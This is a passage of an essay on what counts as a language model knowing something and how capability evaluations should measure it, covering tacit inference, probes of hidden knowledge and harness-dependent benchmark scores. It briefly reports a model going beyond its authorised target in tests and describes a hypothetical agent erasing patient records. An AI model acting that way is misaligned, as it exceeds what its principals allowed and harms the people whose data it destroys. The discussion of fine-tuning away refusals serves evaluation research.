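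A perfect filter on the training data would leave a model without a premise it needs, like the novice birdwatcher. A filter that removes only explicit statements of the conclusion could leave a model that has every premise but has not drawn the inference, like the man with the mule. One quick question could not distinguish the two cases.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Scientists can also leave evidence scattered. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much, usually in the cold, and cut off the blood. Swanson had no patients and did no experiments. His argument went like this:

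1. One set of medical articles reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually thick blood, platelets that clump together easily, and blood vessels that tighten too readily.
2. Another set reported that eating fish oil makes blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump, and blood vessels less prone to tighten.
3. The researchers who wrote about one subject hardly ever cited those who wrote about the other, and nobody had published the connection.
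4. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and someone should test it.

In a small controlled trial published in 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not due to another disease, but not in the rest.

The changes in the blood link the two sets of articles as "mule" links the man's two premises, but Swanson's premises do not entail his conclusion. Fish oil could have thinned patients' blood without helping their fingers. The journals contained an undiscovered good reason to run a trial, but the trial was needed to learn whether fish oil helped patients. Perhaps nobody had even that reason until Swanson read both sets of articles. One could say that the profession had all the information, as with the bank whose tellers each knew part of the rule, but that would not mean that anyone had drawn the conclusion.

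### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had not done what Swanson did. Patel said they had memorised most of what people have written but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two findings pointed to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quotes the blogger's 2023 reply, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them", and adds that this later seemed less clear.

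The reply confuses being able to make a connection when asked with having already made it. The distinction matters because a million findings form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless. A model might see at once that fish oil could help with Raynaud's if someone mentioned the two together, yet never think of it unprompted, just as most of Gick and Holyoak's students never thought of the general when they read about the tumour. Training would not have led it to the connection either, because making the connection would not have helped it predict any article from 1985. Working out that City 50337 was Paris, by contrast, made every distance from that city easier for a model to predict.

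Patel's claim that there had been no discoveries is now out of date, at least in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reports that, as of July 2026, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. At the start of August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra had produced ten results on open problems, with proofs that a computer program had checked step by step. One result constructed a non-sofic group. Mathematicians had not known whether such a group existed since Mikhail Gromov introduced the underlying idea in 1999. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25 per cent of mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

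Companies may announce their successes but not their failures, so a fixed set of problems gives a better idea of how often their systems succeed. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 per cent). Epoch AI counts 17 of the 68 as now solved, including any that people solved without AI. None of the solutions predates the latest published training cutoff among the models tested, so those models are unlikely to have remembered them.

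These proofs are closer to the mule case than Swanson's hypothesis was, because a theorem follows from its premises with certainty. On the simple possible-worlds theory, the models believed the theorems all along. Every other view allows that the models came to believe or know them by working them out, if they believe or know anything. In that respect, the blogger's reply was half right, because the models had not already made these connections, but some could make them when someone posed the problem and let them reason for long enough.

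Patel's medical example is harder to match. Suppose a laboratory gave a model unpublished findings about an enzyme, and the model helped explain them. The model might have contributed an inference, but some of the evidence would have come from the laboratory rather than from literature in the model's training data. To match the example, a model would have to infer on its own what two sets of published articles together imply.

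One way to look for such a case is to train a model only on old texts and see whether it makes discoveries that people made later. Simon Willison describes a project that trains models on text from before 1931. Its researchers cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on everything up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A similar model trained on text up to 1985 could attempt Swanson's problem. The experimenters would have to choose their question carefully, since asking whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's would reveal the connection that Swanson had to find.

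## What a capability evaluation should count as knowing

Anyone who tests a language model has to decide what the question may give away, whether the model may reason before it answers, and how much help it gets. These choices matter a great deal in a capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do rather than what it usually does. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, partly to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm. If the evaluators report that the model "knows" how to make a toxin, they could mean at least four things.

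They may mean that the model gives the right answer at once, with no written reasoning. The number of questions it gets right this way is its *immediate count*. The dispositional account of tacit belief supports using this count, since we say that Cynthia believes she has fewer than 101 beers largely because she would agree without a pause. Audi would add that a quick answer does not show the model had the conclusion beforehand.

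The *reasoned count* is the number of questions the model gets right when it is allowed to write out its steps. It measures what the model is in a position to know if it has time to write. On the strict view, the model can know these answers only after it has worked them out.

Evaluators can also use stronger elicitation. Elicitation is anything they do to bring out a model's best performance, such as improving the prompt, supplying tools, allowing many attempts or training the model further. The resulting *elicited count* suits someone who thinks knowledge is a capacity that includes being able to work things out.

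Finally, researchers can sometimes read the right answer from a model's internal states even though the model does not give it. The *internal count* includes these answers, and it appeals to people who identify belief with stored representations. A follower of Elga and Rayo would see no need to choose among the four counts, and would make an access table showing which answers are available under which conditions.

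### A thousand invented questions

In an invented example, evaluators write 1,000 questions that each require two facts. They ask for the facts separately and find that the model knows both for 900 questions. It answers 540 questions correctly at once and 860 after reasoning. For simplicity, assume that it never answers correctly without knowing both facts, and that reasoning never makes it miss a question it would have got right at once.

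| Claim about the model | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the facts from which the answer follows | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| It answers correctly at once | 540 ÷ 1,000 | 54% |
| It combines the facts it knows at once | 540 ÷ 900 | 60% |
| It answers correctly after reasoning | 860 ÷ 1,000 | 86% |
| It combines the facts it knows after reasoning | 860 ÷ 900 | 96% |

All five claims are true of the same model. But the evaluators could say that it knows 90 per cent of the *answers* only on the core account of tacit belief, which counts easy consequences as believed. For 360 questions, the model has both facts but does not combine them immediately. It can answer 320 of these by reasoning, and the evaluators might get some of the other 40 with stronger elicitation. For the remaining 100 questions, the model lacks a fact, as Angela did before she found the cookies, and reasoning about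 what it has stored will not supply it.

The difference between 54 and 60 per cent matters if the evaluators want to know why the model fails. A model that knew both facts for only 540 questions, and combined them every time, would also score 54 per cent. It would need more information to improve, whereas the model in the example needs a chance to write.

Real results are harder to interpret because a model may answer a question correctly through a shortcut, such as naming Yoko Ono without first identifying John Lennon. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell whether a correct answer comes from the ability they meant to test.

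### Whether the model would succeed if it tried

Although evaluations were already common, Harding and Sharadin (2024) pointed out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers had not examined what it means for a model to have a capability. They adapted an old analysis of human abilities, proposing that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

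They use the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, to show why the word "tried" is needed. Kevin might get every vase right because he has already seen them all with their labels on, or because he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. His success doesn't show that he can detect forgeries in either case. Failure doesn't always show that he can't, since he might be distracted or working in bad light.

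Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying if its output changes when the input changes in a relevant way and stays the same when the input changes in an irrelevant way. They do not assume that models have intentions. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if the 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "+" becomes "plus". If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model will still be right about 23 + 34, but it will also output 57 for 24 + 34, so it does not count as trying to add.

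The test works for two-fact questions too. Evaluators could replace Russ with another fictional husband, which should change the city the model names, and then replace "spouse" with "the person he married", which should not. Harding and Sharadin mention that such changes exposed a fault in BERT. It did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but largely by using simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer.

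Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that are not attempts to answer, and checking whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. They warn against drawing conclusions from very few attempts. They also accept that a test of behaviour cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. To tell those apart, researchers would have to look inside the model.

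This account supports using the elicited count, because success under one suitable set of conditions is enough. It also explains why different kinds of help have different effects. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to try the right task, whereas written reasoning makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

But being able to answer a question differs from already knowing the answer. Someone who holds the strict view can agree with the evaluators in the invented example if they say that the model *can answer* 860 questions, and would object only if they said that the model knew all 860 answers before it started to reason.

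### Whether training reveals an ability or creates it

Evaluators sometimes train a model further before they test it, for example to undo earlier training that makes it refuse. But the extra training may create the ability it was supposed to reveal, just as a student who can answer exam questions after a week of coaching may not have been able to answer them before.

Harding and Sharadin accept much of this. In their view, training a model further produces a different model, because further training differs only in degree from the training that came before. But if very little of it is enough to bring out an ability, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

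The amount of extra training a model needs can be misleading on its own, though. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models regained their ability with viral proteins after a modest amount of training, but that training supplied the sequences the filter had removed. So we also need to know what the training contained. The evaluators in the invented example could train the model on 500 of their questions and test it on the other 500. If it improved only on the questions it had practised, it would have learned those answers, but if it improved on the others as well, the training would have helped it use facts it already had.

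Even then, the model might have acquired a new skill from the extra training, as a logic student does by practising. The scores alone can't rule this out. The distinction matters when asking what the original model knew, but it may not matter when assessing what a criminal could do with a copy of the model, since the criminal could do the extra training too.

Training can also make it hard to say what a model would do if it tried. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt could make it attempt to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They could also require that something the model is reasonably likely to do would lead it to succeed. Real training is much less thorough, and they think it mostly changes how often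 a model tries.

### Information in a model and knowledge in a model

A language model might carry information that we can use without itself knowing that information. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, although the dictionary doesn't know anything, and we can learn which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, although the snow doesn't know. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses the dictionary example to block a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models often tell us the capital of France, so they must know it, and whatever they know they must believe.

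Hofweber and colleagues explain the difference by what makes an internal state defective. A false belief is defective just because it is false. Imagining also represents the world, but it is not belief, because there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. A language model's original training only teaches it to predict text, so a representation inside it does its job if it improves those predictions, even if it is false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with no other training may have no beliefs, but that later training that rewards truthful answers can give its states a new standard and so turn them into beliefs.

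People who rate a model's answers can reward only what seems true to them. Training on those ratings might therefore make an internal state successful when it convinces the raters, even if it is false. The account also makes belief depend on a model's history, so two models with identical weights could differ in whether they believe anything. An evaluation that looked only at answers or internal states could not detect this difference. But the distinction between carrying information and knowing does not depend on that account of belief, and the distinction is a good reason not to treat the internal count as a count of what a model knows.

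Other researchers have tried to turn definitions of knowledge into tests. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five definitions. One requires a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes. The model must also believe whatever follows from that belief, and must not believe anything that implies that it is false.

Fierro and colleagues tried some of these definitions on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that they are. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so it failed the test of coherent belief. When asked to explain step by step, it gave good reasons for counting platypuses as mammals, and the researchers concluded that it had justified true belief. It also passed a looser test of whether a belief leads to mostly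 correct predictions. Whether the model counted as knowing that platypuses are mammals therefore depended on the definition.

Under the coherence test, Aristotle's man would not even know that every mule is sterile, because his beliefs about the animal conflict with that general premise. The definition also brings back the problem of logical omniscience. In practice, Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large sample of consequences, so someone has to choose which ones a model may fairly miss.

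They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| Statement | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Knowledge is justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
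| Knowledge is basic and cannot be analysed | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Knowledge comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge is belief that helps one predict correctly | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| Language models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Language models could know things in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

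The most popular definition among the philosophers surveyed requires intellectual virtue, roughly that a person reaches a belief by aiming at the truth. It is also one of the hardest to test, and Fierro and colleagues say that how to do so is an open question. Researchers who measure what language models know mostly use something closer to plain true belief, which nearly half of the philosophers rejected. The survey covered about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists and left out the requirement to believe what follows, so it does not show what either group would say about a model that has two facts and has not combined them.

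A simpler approach is to treat belief as confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-4o to answer school mathematics problems and state its confidence in its answers. Given only the question, it reported an average confidence of 92 per cent but was right 24 per cent of the time. When they also gave it an explanation, its confidence rose to 99 per cent and its accuracy to 97 per cent. High stated confidence was therefore very weak evidence that this model, now an old one, had worked out the answer.

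### Facts that a model never states

The internal count matters because models do not always give the answers that researchers can find inside them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights roughly 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label a musician records for or who wrote a book. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing.

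They then measured knowledge by how well a method ranks the candidates. For a given question, the score is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one ranks higher:

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer ranks higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Three of their methods used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. A fourth used a *probe*, a simple classifier that they trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the model's internal state.

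One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It gave "Volvo" about 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model gave the right answer a higher probability in only three of them, so *K* was 3/8. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so it scored 8/8.

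Across all the questions, the probe scored on average about 40 per cent higher than the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Luck could explain some of these cases if there were only a few different wrong answers, but a random ranking would put the right answer above 99 wrong ones only once in a hundred times.

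When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the answers a model had produced, average accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 per cent. When they also added the right answer to the candidates, it rose to 32 per cent. The probe could often identify the right answer once the researchers had supplied it.

For this reason, their term "hidden knowledge" is generous. A person who recognises "dreamt" as a word ending in "mt" may fairly say that she already knew it. But here the probe picks out the right answer, while the model itself may go on answering "BMW". The results show that the model carries information that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones. They also concern single facts that a model could have read, so they resemble Kate's forgotten date more than the mule. To test for inference, researchers would have to look for a conclusion that the model had never read, and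 then check whether that conclusion affects the model's behaviour.

### One model with two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark requires a system to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. It tests learning and inference, so neither score measures how many facts the model knew.

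ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it keeps from one move to the next. With the standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse previous work. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

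Keeping earlier working seems to have mattered more than the amount of new reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. The comparison is like giving two equally able people a long puzzle and taking away one person's working after each move.

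Test conditions can also change which model scores higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent, which is above Sol's first score and below its second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold gain, so its baseline was presumably higher than 7.8 per cent.

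In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejected any harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Harding and Sharadin would also allow different settings for different models, because the same conditions can hold one model back more than another. However, this makes it harder to know whether the models got equally good settings.

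A score reported without its test conditions is easy to misread. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent in its opening summary. Several news outlets then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though Sol had used the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did the same.

### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Someone who wants to show that a model *cannot* help with an attack needs the elicited count. The immediate count would be badly misleading, because an attacker can let the model reason, try many prompts and ask again. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. It would be useless as a product, but an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about harmful abilities, where success in a single situation may be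 cause for concern.

Failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails in 300 independent attempts, evaluators can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time, and only under the conditions they used. If attackers could obtain the weights, the evaluators should also train the model further. The objection that training may create the ability is then much weaker, if the evaluators use only data and computing power that an attacker could get.

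Capability evaluations should test whether a model can confirm an answer as well as produce one. Gekhman and colleagues found that models were often better at judging an answer than at generating it, and an attacker may already have a list of candidates to check. The model would give that attacker limited help in a case like the Volvo B58, where Gemma was as likely to judge "BMW Group" correct as "Volvo Buses".

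Whether the model has knowledge in Hofweber and colleagues' sense hardly matters for this purpose, because a poisoner can learn as much from a handbook, which has no knowledge.

### Promising reliable performance

A customer needs to know how often the model will succeed under the conditions she will use it in. In the invented example, the relevant figure is 54 per cent if her software makes the model answer at once and 86 per cent if it allows reasoning. Telling her that the model combines 96 per cent of the facts it knows would not help, because some of her questions will require facts it lacks.

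If a job depends on five such questions and the model's mistakes are independent, even 86 per cent accuracy after reasoning means it will get all five right only about 47 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, it will do so about 5 per cent of the time. If a developer promised reliability based on the model's best attempt out of fifty, the customer would rarely see that level of performance.

Memorisation matters less here than in a test of general ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin works for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has seen before. He can do that job well even if he can't detect forgeries in general. His limitation will disappoint the auctioneer only when a new vase arrives, so the test questions should resemble the ones the customer will ask.

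### What the system was aware of when it acted

Suppose an AI agent reads in one file that server 12 holds patient records, and in another that a clean-up command will erase servers 10 to 15. It runs the command. Its owner then asks, "Did you know you were deleting patient records?"

None of the usual scores shows whether the agent knew beforehand that the command would delete the records. When asked, the agent may well say at once that the command deleted them, but the owner has just put the two facts together for it by asking. A high elicited count would show only that the agent could have worked it out beforehand. A court might call that constructive knowledge or negligence in a person, but it would not be actual knowledge.

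The best evidence comes from before the agent ran the command. If it wrote "this will erase the patient records" and then continued, it had drawn the conclusion. If it wrote nothing like that, it might still have drawn the conclusion inside its layers. Researchers who had saved its internal states could look for a representation of the loss and change it to see whether the agent would act differently, as Massoli and colleagues did with the middle items in their looped models. If they found the representation but changing it didn't affect the action, they still wouldn't know whether the agent was using the information. "Aware" here means only that the conclusion was available to guide the action, not that the agent is conscious.

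Counting how often a system does something wrong also does not show whether it drew the relevant inference. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in one test, and that Astra never did. These figures help predict what the models will do, but a model that exceeds its limits because it has not connected an instruction with a target needs a different remedy from one that has made the connection and carries on.

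### The case for a single standard

Using different counts for different purposes lets developers choose whichever is most flattering. A company could cite the immediate count when a regulator asks about weapons and the elicited count when it advertises, thus claiming that the same model both does and does not know chemistry. A single standard would prevent this. It would also let people compare models and track their progress from year to year, which is a good reason for ARC Prize to keep a standard harness. People ordinarily expect "knows" to mean the same thing in a safety report as in an advertisement.

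The elicited count measures what a model can do, which is what evaluators want to know, but a customer who relied on it would expect more than she would get. The agent that erased server 12 would also count as having known everything it could have worked out. That would repeat the mistake of treating a company as aware of a conclusion because its employees separately knew the facts that support it. With the immediate count, evaluators would miss abilities that an attacker could bring out by adding one sentence to the prompt.

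Making developers choose a count before they see the results is the better way to stop them from choosing a flattering one. They could name the count for each purpose and publish the test conditions with the score. They could also test every model both under one shared set of conditions and under the settings that suit it best. In a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, the invented example would then read: "The model answered 54 per cent of these questions at once and 86 per cent after reasoning. It knew both of the required facts for 90 per cent." People who disagree about tacit belief could all accept that report.

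A judge or regulator applying a rule that contains the word "knew" would still have to decide whether the rule covers only what a system had concluded or also what it should have worked out, and no evaluation can settle that question.
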